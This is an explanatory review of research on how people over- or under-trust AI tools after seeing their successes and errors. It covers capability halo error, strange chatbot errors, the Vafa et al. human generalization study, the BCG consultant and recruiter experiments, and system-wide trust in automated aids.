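Dreyfuss and Raux tested a milder form of this prediction, using mathematics problems with the same success rates. For each of 60 problems, half of them easy and half hard, participants assigned the problem to either a randomly selected person or the AI, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. They then made a final decision, for more money, about who should do ten problems of each kind.

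Some participants used an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and typed out its example answers. Others used the same AI presented as a "black box", with no human references. The researchers assumed that people would project less onto the black box and so be less likely to give it every task.

In the final decision, 34 percent of participants with Morgan gave all the problems to the AI, compared with 15 percent of those with the black box. The best choice was to give the AI only the hard problems, which 55 percent did with Morgan and 73 percent did with the black box. Even with Morgan, most participants divided the work, which someone who projected fully would never do.

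These results come from only 59 and 58 people, so the difference in over-adoption is about 20 people against 9. An earlier, larger sample of 150 and 159 people also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but people were no more likely to make the best choice. The researchers think many in the earlier sample misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they told the second sample which problems were grade-school level and which were high-school level. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for better decisions still comes only from the smaller sample.

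The black box also lowered people's initial expectations, which could alone have made them less willing to give it all the problems. But adjusting for those expectations left the gap in over-adoption almost unchanged, at about 20 percentage points. Participants' beliefs suggest more directly that the human-like presentation made people treat skill at easy problems and skill at hard ones as the same thing. Those who thought Morgan was good at easy problems also tended to think it was good at hard ones, while for the black box the two beliefs were less closely related and, by the end, uncorrelated.

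Given the success rates in this experiment, people would lose much more by rejecting the AI for its failures on easy problems than by trusting it with everything. Someone who made the best choice could expect 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for someone who gave everything to the AI and 10.1 for someone who refused to use it.

### Strange errors from a parenting chatbot

In the third experiment, participants judged errors by how strange they were rather than by how hard the task was. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. Dreyfuss and Raux searched real conversations for pairs in which parents had asked the same question in different words and received equally useless answers, but one misunderstanding was stranger.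 When parents asked which brand of car seat to buy, for example, one answer explained where in the car to install the seat and the other discussed brands of baby food.

The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers from Dewey, followed by two useless ones. Half of the participants saw more understandable errors and half saw stranger ones. The drop in people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy was 80 percent larger after the stranger errors, and the drop in their trust was 75 percent larger. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or a link to parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 39 percent of those who had seen the stranger errors and 49 percent of the others. Over the next three weeks, about 6 people who had seen the stranger errors (1.3 percent) used Dewey, compared with about 15 of the others (3.3 percent).

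The researchers point out that Dewey is highly accurate overall, so some participants turned away from a good tool. But one accurate chatbot doesn't prove that strange errors carry no extra information. Testing that would require comparing many chatbots to see whether those that make stranger errors also make more errors.

An obvious mistake may also make people ignore the AI's next piece of advice. In an experiment from *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants could revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation. In some rounds, the AI contradicted something a participant was almost sure of, and the participant hardly changed their mind. On the next task, participants revised their beliefs 10.7 percent of the time, compared with 22.0 percent otherwise. The researchers call this only suggestive, because most of these rounds came from people who rarely revised their beliefs anyway.

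### When the difficulty of the errors made little difference

A more recent experiment found no clear effect of task difficulty on participants' behaviour. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

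Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which paid 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price, and participants paid it only if their bid was at least as high. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid what the chance is worth to you, so the bids measure how much people were willing to rely on the tool.

More errors led to lower bids, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors. Participants bid 23 cents on average after seeing failures on easy diagrams and 25 after seeing failures on hard ones, but that difference was not statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the true difference could still be about 3 cents, as much as the effect of two extra errors, so the experiment doesn't show that difficulty is irrelevant.

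The result also conflicts less with human projection than it may seem to. Every group saw the tool attempt the same ten diagrams, so a tool that failed more of the easy ones had succeeded on more of the hard ones. In the earlier example, a solver that gets only one of the two problems right has a 37.5 percent chance of being strong, whether it solves the easy one or the hard one. The simplest version of item response theory implies the same for any fixed set of tasks, because its estimate of ability depends only on the number of correct answers. Someone who projected fully in this way would therefore have made the same bid in both groups. Dreyfuss and Raux avoided this balancing effect by revealing a single result.

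Anthis and colleagues expected lower bids after failures on easy diagrams for a different reason. They thought an AI with un-human-like errors would seem unpredictable and that people would pay less for an uncertain result. They now suggest that people can accept a strange pattern if it is clear enough. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people readily use one. The diagram tool's pattern may have been similarly clear, since its errors were all at one end of the difficulty range and participants saw a summary of its results before bidding.

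Failures on easy diagrams did seem to affect beliefs. Participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the experiment, and their ratings fell more if the tool had failed on easy diagrams. The evidence is fairly weak (one-sided p = 0.036), and the statements were about AI in general, not this tool. But the result agrees with earlier work by Papenmeier and colleagues. According to Anthis and colleagues, that work found that people thought a model was less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy.

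Among people who had seen five errors, those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less if the errors were on easy diagrams, while those who followed AI more closely did not. Perhaps people who have heard about AI's odd failures no longer expect it to struggle with the same things people do. But the researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis with many comparisons, so it needs a separate test.

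### Does a human-like AI seem more capable?

Users of a general-purpose assistant use all its skills through one interface. When their beliefs about it carry over from one task to another, Biswas and colleagues interpret this as a sign that users picture a single agent instead of forming separate expectations for each task. A name and a conversational style could plausibly strengthen that impression, as the experiment with Morgan suggests.

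A human-like style does not necessarily make people think an AI is more capable overall. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with different versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The most human-like version had a name, used informal language and emojis, varied its response speed and showed warmth. People rated it about 0.4 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the most machine-like version, but no more competent or intelligent. In a game played for real money, they entrusted almost exactly the same amount to both. The results varied by country, with higher self-reported trust among some Brazilian participants and lower trust among some Japanese ones.

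Both findings could be right, because Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured how capable people thought the chatbot was, while the black-box experiment also showed how closely people linked its skills. A human-like style could strengthen that link without raising the overall rating. The chatbot conversations also lasted only about four minutes and covered everyday topics such as food, so participants had little chance to compare one skill with another.

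### Displayed reasoning and the fallacy of composition

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and users often see these steps or a summary of them. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that seeing this reasoning can lead people to credit a model with skills it has not shown. They call it a "fallacy of composition" when people infer from a model's strong performance on a narrow task that it is competent at many others. For example, a doctor who sees a model detect pneumonia on chest scans may assume that it can also diagnose rarer diseases.

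According to Lack and colleagues, phrases such as "I initially assume" or "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a model seem to think as a person does. Many human skills rely on general capacities that also help with other tasks, so someone who thinks the model has those capacities may expect its skills to extend as far as a person's would. People defer to the model only if they also think it knows more or reasons better than they do, since most of us would not let just anyone calculate a drug dose. Lack and colleagues argue that the long-standing image of computers as precise and objective encourages that belief.

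Lack and colleagues' argument is conceptual, and they did not run an experiment. They say only that human-like presentation "may act as a moderator", meaning it may change how readily people make the mistake. They support the general tendency with studies of how people extend what they know about one member of a category to others, not studies of how people judge AI. Their use of "fallacy" is too broad if it covers every inference from a narrow skill to a wider one, including those that a real correlation supports.

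The black-box experiment supports part of the argument, because people linked two kinds of mathematics problem more closely when the AI seemed human-like. But it covered only mathematics and did not vary whether people saw the AI's reasoning. A direct test would show people a model's answers on one skill, with or without the reasoning, and ask them to predict its results on several other skills that the researchers had measured.

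Some experiments have tested whether seeing a model's reasoning makes people more likely to accept its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. The participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and another also saw the model's full reasoning.

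The group that saw the reasoning accepted 75 percent of the correct answers, compared with 60 percent in the answer-only group. Both groups accepted 54 percent of the wrong answers. The paper's abstract describes a broader effect, saying that reasoning made people accept more answers whether they were right or wrong. That description better fits another group, who saw an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer. They accepted 74 percent of the correct answers and 58 percent of the wrong ones. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so the 4-point rise in wrong answers accepted could easily be chance.

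When people said that the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time, but only 56 percent of their judgements were correct. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted 36 percent of the answers and judged 67 percent correctly. Palod and colleagues did not ask participants what else they thought the model could do, so someone persuaded by its reasoning about physics might still have doubted its ability in chemistry.

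## Can a more capable model do worse when people choose its tasks?

A better model can give worse results if its successes lead people to give it tasks it does badly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed that this can happen in principle and looked for signs of it in eight language models. Their argument is sound, but their evidence that it happened with GPT-4 is weak, mostly because of how they scored the models.

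### Fixed questions and chosen questions

A benchmark gives every model the same questions. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of the test that goes to question *x*, and let *t* be 1 if the answer of model *f* is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model's score is then

$$\sum_x p(x)\,t(x, f(x))$$

Outside a test, people decide what to ask, and they may ask different things of different models. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace *p*(*x*) with *h*(*x*|*f*), the share of questions *x* among those that people choose to give to model *f*:

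$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x, f(x))$$

Suppose one model correctly answers every question that another does, and some more. It can never score lower than the weaker model on a fixed set of questions, but it can when people choose which questions to give each model. The proof is a case in which people give the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right, so the better model scores 0 and the weaker one scores 1. Nobody would choose questions this way, so the proof establishes only that the ranking can change.

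In a second, more realistic example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. After trying both, a user might see that the first model is only good for arithmetic but mistakenly conclude that the second can do any mathematics. If the user has 100 questions of each kind, they give the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it gets all 100 right. They give the second model all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right, or 67 percent.

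The second model is less accurate in use, but it isn't necessarily less useful. It supplies 100 more correct answers than the first, along with 100 wrong ones. If the user would otherwise have no answer to the calculus questions, the second model is the better choice as long as a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good. The reversal therefore matters most where mistakes do serious harm.

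### What 18,972 judgements showed

The *human generalization function* describes how a person, after seeing a model's answer to one question, revises their belief that it will answer another correctly. To measure it, Vafa and colleagues asked people online to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 examples covering 79 tasks. Of those tasks, 57 came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions on subjects such as law and physics, and 22 came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen by its designers because language models did poorly on them.

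In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most pairs changed nobody's beliefs. Random sampling would have filled most of the survey with such pairs, so the researchers ran it in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. They drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions and the rest from outside that tenth.

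Even the most promising pairs often had no effect. The researchers' final test used 492 pairs, two-thirds from the top 1 percent of BERT's predictions and one-third from the bottom 1 percent, and they asked at least eight people about each. Only 43 percent of the pairs led most people to change their belief. Even if all of those came from the top group, at least a third of that group had no effect on most people.

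The changes that did occur followed a pattern. Given one pair of questions that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT identified the one that did about 81 percent of the time. A formula based only on whether the first answer was correct scored 60 percent, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task scored 69 percent.

BERT also predicted that people would react more often to errors. Over 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance of a change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. This difference may not be a bias, because someone who thinks a model has an 80 percent chance of being right already expects a success, so a success should change the estimate little. For the estimate to be right on average, a failure must lower it four times as far as a success raises it.

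Some of BERT's predictions resemble human projection. It predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about colours would do little to raise people's confidence in a model's chemistry ability, while a wrong answer would probably lower it. One respondent explained a change of mind by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

In a smaller experiment, some answers came from people and others from language models, and respondents did not know which were which. When respondents were confident that the next answer would be correct, they were right more often if a person was answering. They could not have applied a special rule to AI, so the same way of generalising must have worked better for predicting people's answers. The experiment used only school chemistry questions and logic puzzles, and 15 people supplied the human answers.

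### What unchanged beliefs imply about halo error

People in the survey mostly generalised between questions that they thought were related, as people did when they watched Soh and colleagues' household robot. This is evidence that halo error is not indiscriminate, since one good answer did not raise expectations about everything. BERT predicted, for example, that a correct answer about a television sitcom would not affect people's confidence in a model's arithmetic.

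But a single answer is weak evidence, so it should barely change the expectations of even someone who thinks all of a model's skills are related. Suppose a person expects a model to succeed 70 percent of the time at one skill, and gives that estimate as much weight as 20 past answers. One success should raise the estimate to about 71.4 percent. If the person carries 30 percent of that change over to another skill, the estimate for that skill rises by less than half a percentage point, and few people would report such a small change. Larger effects could build up over many answers, as may have happened with the trivia players and the participants Biswas and colleagues studied.

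Respondents may also have started the survey with a high opinion of AI in general. This would have raised their first estimates for every question, and the survey's measure of changes in belief would not have detected it.

### How GPT-4 fell from first to last

To compare models, Vafa and colleagues used a measure they call weighted accuracy. Let *y* be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be a person's belief that it will. The score for that question is

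$$y\,b + w\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

A person who puts the chance of success, *b*, at 70 percent scores 0.7 if the model is right and 0.3*w* if it is wrong, where *w* is how many times worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. The person should use the model only when *b* is at least *w*/(1 + *w*), which is 50 percent for a weight of 1 and 99 percent for a weight of 99. The researchers averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible average, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

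The researchers simulated people's beliefs about the eight models instead of asking people about each one. They put 500 random pairs of questions to every model and used BERT to predict whether seeing a model's answer to the first question would change a person's belief about how it would do on the second. If BERT predicted no change, they kept the initial belief. Otherwise, they adjusted it using the average beliefs that respondents had reported after seeing right and wrong answers.

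| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50 percent threshold and the worst at 99 percent, where Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first. The scores at 99 percent differ by at most 0.013, about one point out of 100, and the paper gives no margins of error. With a second scoring method, GPT-4 also came last at 99 percent but was still the best at 95 percent.

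### What the scores at 99 percent measure

What the score measures is a bigger problem than how small the differences are. At a weight of 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong. A score of about 0.38 means that, on average, the simulated people gave the model a little over a 60 percent chance of correctly answering questions it went on to fail. That was true of all eight models. The reversal arises because the simulated people were slightly more confident in GPT-4 on the questions it failed than in Alpaca on the questions it failed.

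Dividing by the highest possible score also largely removes the effect of how often each model fails. Suppose one model fails 50 questions out of 100 and another fails 20. On the questions each model fails, people's average confidence that it will answer correctly is 61 percent for the first and 62 percent for the second. If people use each model with a probability equal to their confidence, they will accept about 30 wrong answers from the first and 12 from the second, but the second model would still score lower at the 99 percent threshold.

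The measure can also penalise justified confidence in a model. Suppose a user knows that a model is right 80 percent of the time but can't tell which questions it will fail, and so gives it an 80 percent chance on every question. At a weight of 99, this user scores 0.22, while an equally well-informed user of a model that is right half the time scores 0.50. But a person who required 99 percent certainty would use neither model, so the better model could do no extra harm.

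This probably explains much of the reversal. GPT-4 answers more questions correctly, so the simulated people saw it succeed more often on the first question and raised their estimates for the second, even when it was going to fail. Anyone who learns from successes but can't predict which questions a model will fail would do the same. The result suggests that people could not identify GPT-4's failures, which is a problem, but it does not show that they would have been better off with Alpaca. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* (2024), a news article about the research, goes too far in reporting that more capable models tend to do worse in high-stakes situations.

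There are other reasons for caution. Each simulated belief followed one observed answer, while real users often see dozens. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with newer ones. Simulated beliefs can be unreliable too. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared six language models with 391 people who read online comments about discussion topics. All six failed to reproduce how those people changed their views. Those six models worked from descriptions of each person, whereas BERT had learned from thousands of answers to the same survey, so BERT's simulation should be better. But the researchers who used BERT tested it on whether people's beliefs would change, and weighted accuracy also depends on how strong those beliefs are.

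### When a better AI leads people to check less

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, found another way a better AI can lead to worse results. In their mathematical model, a worker uses AI on every project and chooses only how long to spend checking its work. Some people overestimate the AI because they assume its strong benchmark results extend to untested tasks, a mistake called capability halo error.

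The worker first spends a fixed time *t*₀ setting up a project. An AI of capability *a* then succeeds with probability 1 − *e*⁻ᵃ. The worker spends a further time *t* checking the result, and if the AI has failed, repairs it with probability 1 − *e*⁻ᵗ. The expected number of successful projects per hour is

$$\frac{1 - e^{-(a+t)}}{t + t_0}$$

More checking makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker chooses the *t* that would maximise this number if their estimate of *a* were correct.

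Suppose that setting up a project takes one hour, and that an hour of checking repairs 63 percent of failures. The formula then gives these numbers of successful projects per 100 hours:

| AI's success rate without checking | Worker judges *a* correctly | Worker doubles *a* | Worker halves *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 18% | 35.1 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| 29% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
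| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 45.2 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 18 to 29 percent, the worker who overestimates it drops from 33.8 successful projects to 29.3, fewer than with no AI. This worker thinks the improved AI succeeds half the time, and so skips checking its work and starts the next project. Once the AI really does succeed half the time, skipping the checks is the right choice and the loss disappears.

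Qi and Wang prove that such a dip always occurs if the worker overestimates the AI by a large enough factor. It never occurs if the worker underestimates the AI, but output then grows more slowly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reports a similar result from another mathematical model, in which overestimating an AI widens the range of conditions where handing work to it lowers quality.

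The dip depends on strong assumptions. The worker loses only the time spent on a failed project, so skipping the checks can be sensible even when half the projects fail. A worker who was penalized for failures would check more. The worker also overestimates every new version by the same factor and never learns from the results. Qi and Wang defend this by pointing out that AI performance varies between tasks, that new models arrive quickly, and that people who overrule an AI often never find out whether it was right. These are good reasons to expect slow learning, but a worker whose output fell after an upgrade would have some reason to start checking again.

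### Experiments with assigned tasks

A more capable AI could also do harm when it relies on the same evidence as the person using it. If both remember the same textbook rule, the person may treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, and a stronger AI can make this mistake worse. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) worked out when this could reduce accuracy. If the person completely ignores the overlap and gives the AI's evidence *β* times its proper weight, it can happen only when the person already has more than a 1 − *β*/2 share of the AI's evidence.

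Kong and colleagues then estimated *β* using data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which recorded people answering benchmark questions with help from GPT-4o or a small Llama model. The 643 participants gave the AI's evidence only about 0.285 of the weight it deserved. At that weight, a stronger AI could reduce accuracy only if more than 86 percent of the evidence overlapped, and the estimated overlap was fairly small. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people using GPT-4o still did worse than GPT-4o alone because they trusted it too little.

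*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) found something similar among more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of whom worked with one of 13 models. Experts graded the work on analysis and writing tasks out of 7. People without AI averaged 3.5, and people with it averaged about 4.3, however much computing power had gone into training their model. The weakest models scored between 3.3 and 3.7 on their own, so people improved the models' drafts. The strongest scored between about 5 and 6, and people made those drafts worse. Participants earned a bonus for a grade of 5 or more, so many of those with the best models could have earned more by submitting the AI's answer unchanged. Each year of model progress still cut the time per task by about 8 percent.

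In Merali's experiment, better models produced faster work of about the same quality, with no sign that they did worse. But Merali assigned the tasks, as Chang and colleagues did, so neither experiment could show whether people give a stronger model the wrong tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux let people choose which mathematics problems to give an AI, and some gave it too many, but they tested only one level of AI ability. A direct test would let people try a weaker and a stronger model, choose tasks for each, and then count the errors and measure their consequences.

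## What happens when professionals rely on AI beyond its competence?

In Merali's experiment, better models made professionals faster without making their work worse. But in the field experiment that introduced the jagged frontier, about half of the participants got a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 did it badly. These participants were less likely to find the right answer if they could use GPT-4.

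### Consultants inside and outside the frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7 percent of the firm's consultants who do not manage others. Each consultant first did a practice task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do the main task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and videos and documents on how to prompt it well. GPT-4 was the most capable model available at the time, in mid-2023. As an incentive, the firm commended the top 20 percent to their supervisors, and the bottom 5 percent lost a credit that affected their annual bonus.

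One group of 385 consultants planned a new shoe for a neglected market in 18 steps, which included suggesting ideas, dividing customers into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had tested these steps beforehand to make sure GPT-4 could do them well from simple prompts.

The other 373 consultants advised an imaginary chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most room to grow. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed how to read it. The researchers started with the kind of case the firm uses in job interviews. They revised and retested it several times, until GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even with the instructions, the spreadsheet and the notes.

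| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality of answers (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last step | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand: coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 helped the consultants a great deal with the shoe task. Those who had done badly on the practice task gained the most, but those who had done well also improved. On the brand case, about 35 percent of recommendations were wrong in the two AI groups combined, compared with about 16 percent in the group without AI, a difference of 19 percentage points.

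The consultants who had received prompting advice did worst on the brand case. They were about 11 percentage points less likely to be right than those who had GPT-4 without the advice, and they finished about five minutes sooner. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the evidence for the difference in time is stronger (p = 0.02). The advice may have made people more confident in GPT-4 and so less inclined to reread the interview notes, but this is a guess because the researchers did not measure confidence.

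The recommendations written with AI also read better, even when they were wrong. Graders who did not know the right answer scored how clear and persuasive each one was. Without AI, consultants who chose the wrong brand averaged 5.3 out of 10, and those who chose the right one averaged 6.0. Consultants who chose the wrong brand with AI scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those who chose it without AI, after adjustment for their backgrounds. A manager would probably have found a wrong recommendation written with AI more convincing than a right one written without it. Only about 20 people got the case wrong without AI, so the exact figures are uncertain, but AI also improved these scores in the sample as a whole.

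### What the consultants believed

The experiment measured how well people performed, but not what they thought GPT-4 could do or whether its earlier successes had led them to expect another. It also could not test for carry-over between the tasks, because nobody did both. The consultants who worked on the brands had not first watched GPT-4 write a good press release for a shoe. They may have formed an impression of it from earlier use, from other people or from its work on the case itself.

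Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that losses like these can arise when an AI performs exceptionally well on neighbouring tasks. Their results show that GPT-4 could be very good at one consulting task and harmful on another, but not that its skill at the first caused people to trust it with the second.

The researchers looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the 19-point fall shows how much harm its wrong answer did in one case, not how often AI misleads consultants. A current model might well solve that case, and the same consultants would then presumably do better with AI than without it.

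*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, where several of the researchers work, attributes the fall to over-reliance. This is reasonable, since consultants without AI usually solved the case and those with AI spent less time on it. But the experiment can't show why consultants would have over-relied on GPT-4. They may have mistakenly believed it was good at this kind of analysis, which would be capability halo error, or they may have failed to check an answer they had no particular reason to believe, which would be automation bias.

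### Why people stop checking

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. An error of omission is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. A consultant could have made both mistakes on the brand case. They could have overlooked a clue in the interview notes because GPT-4's analysis left it out, and then recommended the wrong brand because GPT-4 had picked it.

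Complacency is a closely related problem, in which people monitor an automated system less than they should. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. In their account, the two problems overlap, and attention plays a central part in both.

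Even someone with plenty of attention to spare has a reason to check a reliable system less. Let *q* be the chance that the system is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would find the mistake, *L* the cost of letting a mistake through and *k* the cost of checking. A check is worth making only if

$$q\,d\,L > k$$

Suppose that checking an AI's answer takes five minutes and always catches a mistake, and that each missed mistake wastes an hour. Checking then saves time only if the AI is wrong more than one time in 12, or about 8 percent of the time. A worker whose AI is wrong 10 percent of the time should check every answer, and no mistakes will get through. If the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, the worker should check nothing, and five mistakes will get through in every 100 answers. Skipping the checks saves the worker more time than the mistakes waste, but an employer, client or patient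 who cares mainly about accuracy is worse off.

This reasoning uses the worker's own estimate of *q*, so a worker who overrates the AI will skip checks worth making, as in Qi and Wang's model. Experience with a reliable system can make this worse. Someone who checks 20 outputs from a system that is wrong 1 percent of the time has an 82 percent chance of finding no errors, and may conclude that checking is a waste of time. If the system were wrong 10 percent of the time, that chance would be only 12 percent. According to a set of slides in NASA's online academy, the more a system automates, the more it helps when it works and the more trouble it causes when it fails, partly because people have lost track of the situation.

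### Recruiters who knew how accurate their AI was

A separate field experiment by Dell'Acqua, the lead researcher on the consultant study, comes closer to isolating complacency, because participants knew how accurate their AI was. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a software job. He told them to judge applicants only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so he could tell which decisions were right.

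Each recruiter randomly received a perfect AI, one that was about 85 percent accurate, one that was about 75 percent accurate, or no AI. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy. Recruiters also saw whether their decisions were correct on the first 12 applications, eight of which they reviewed with the AI's advice. Only the remaining 32 applications counted.

Recruiters with any of the three AIs did better on average than those without one. But those with the 75 percent AI did better than those with the 85 percent AI. This difference was statistically significant on a 10-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, though not on whether the decision was right. Recruiters with the weaker AI also followed its advice less often, spent longer on each application and opened more sections of it.

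The result is often overstated. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a passage from Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The comparison with no AI is wrong, because the high-quality AI, which was 85 percent accurate, helped on average.

Dell’Acqua had predicted this pattern with a mathematical model. In the model, a recruiter can always find out the truth about an applicant by making an effort, but skips the review if the AI's advice leaves little enough doubt. If a review is worth the effort only when the chance of a wrong decision is above 10 percent, a recruiter who is 85 percent sure after seeing the advice will do a full review and decide correctly. A recruiter who is 92 percent sure will skip it and be wrong 8 percent of the time. Decisions are therefore always right with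 a useless AI or a perfect one, but not with an imperfect AI that is good enough for the recruiter to skip the review.

The model also implies that people who underrate an AI make more accurate decisions, because they keep checking when others would stop, and that people who overrate it make less accurate ones, because they stop sooner.

Inattention probably does not explain the whole result. A recruiter who always copied the 85 percent AI, without reading any applications, would have been right about 85 percent of the time. To beat that, recruiters with the 75 percent AI would have had to correct more than 40 percent of its mistakes without overruling any of its correct advice. More likely, some recruiters with the better AI overruled it when it was right. The results for experienced recruiters support this. They did better than less experienced colleagues when they had the weakest AI, but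 worse when they had the 85 percent AI or the perfect one, where overruling the advice was always a mistake. Experience seems to have made recruiters more willing to overrule the AI, whether or not it was right.

The recruiters in this experiment knew the AI's accuracy on the exact task they were doing, so they did not have to infer it from its performance on other tasks. Even so, those with the more accurate AI put in less effort.

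### When one aid among several fails

Neither experiment shows how the reliability of one automated function affects trust in another. Human-factors researchers have studied this in systems with several automated aids. People may judge each aid on its own record (*component-specific trust*) or judge the aids as a unit, so that a failure in one lowers their trust in the rest (*system-wide trust*). Keller and Rice compared these possibilities in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009).

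Early studies found that people can trust some parts of an automated system more than others. According to a literature review in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022), Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in the early 1990s, with three subsystems that they could control by hand or leave to the machine. When one subsystem sometimes failed, operators' trust in it could fall without affecting their trust in the other two.

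Later experiments mostly found the opposite. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight while also doing a tracking task by hand. Each gauge had an automated aid. The two aids differed in reliability, but participants did not judge them separately. The unreliable aid made up half of the system, so it was perhaps unsurprising that some distrust spread to the other. Rice and other colleagues then tested four and eight gauges. One faulty aid among eight still lowered trust in the others, and false alarms lowered it more than missed problems did.

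Distrust can spread between devices with little in common. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight. Some, chosen at random, imagined that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. They trusted the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat-back screens less than those who imagined an uneventful flight. In a second survey, 120 people imagined a trip in a rental car, and those whose low-fuel light was faulty trusted systems such as the brakes and cruise control less. The only trait the researchers found that predicted this loss of trust was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail.

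These surveys don't show that people were making a mistake, because a plane whose oxygen masks drop for no reason may be badly maintained, and that is some reason to worry about its landing gear. System-wide trust is harder to justify in experiments where participants could watch a perfect aid perform, trial after trial. Lopez and colleagues describe one study that gave people feedback on every component. The feedback stopped them from trusting all the components equally, but one unreliable component still lowered trust in the reliable ones.

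Halo error works in the other direction, with good aids raising trust in a bad one. If people treated eight aids as a unit, and seven were perfect while the eighth was right 70 percent of the time, they would expect each aid to be right about 96 percent of the time and would trust the faulty one far too much. This follows from the idea of system-wide trust, but the researchers mostly examined trust in the good aids. Their studies are therefore better evidence for the horns effect, in which one failure lowers expectations about everything else, than for halo error.

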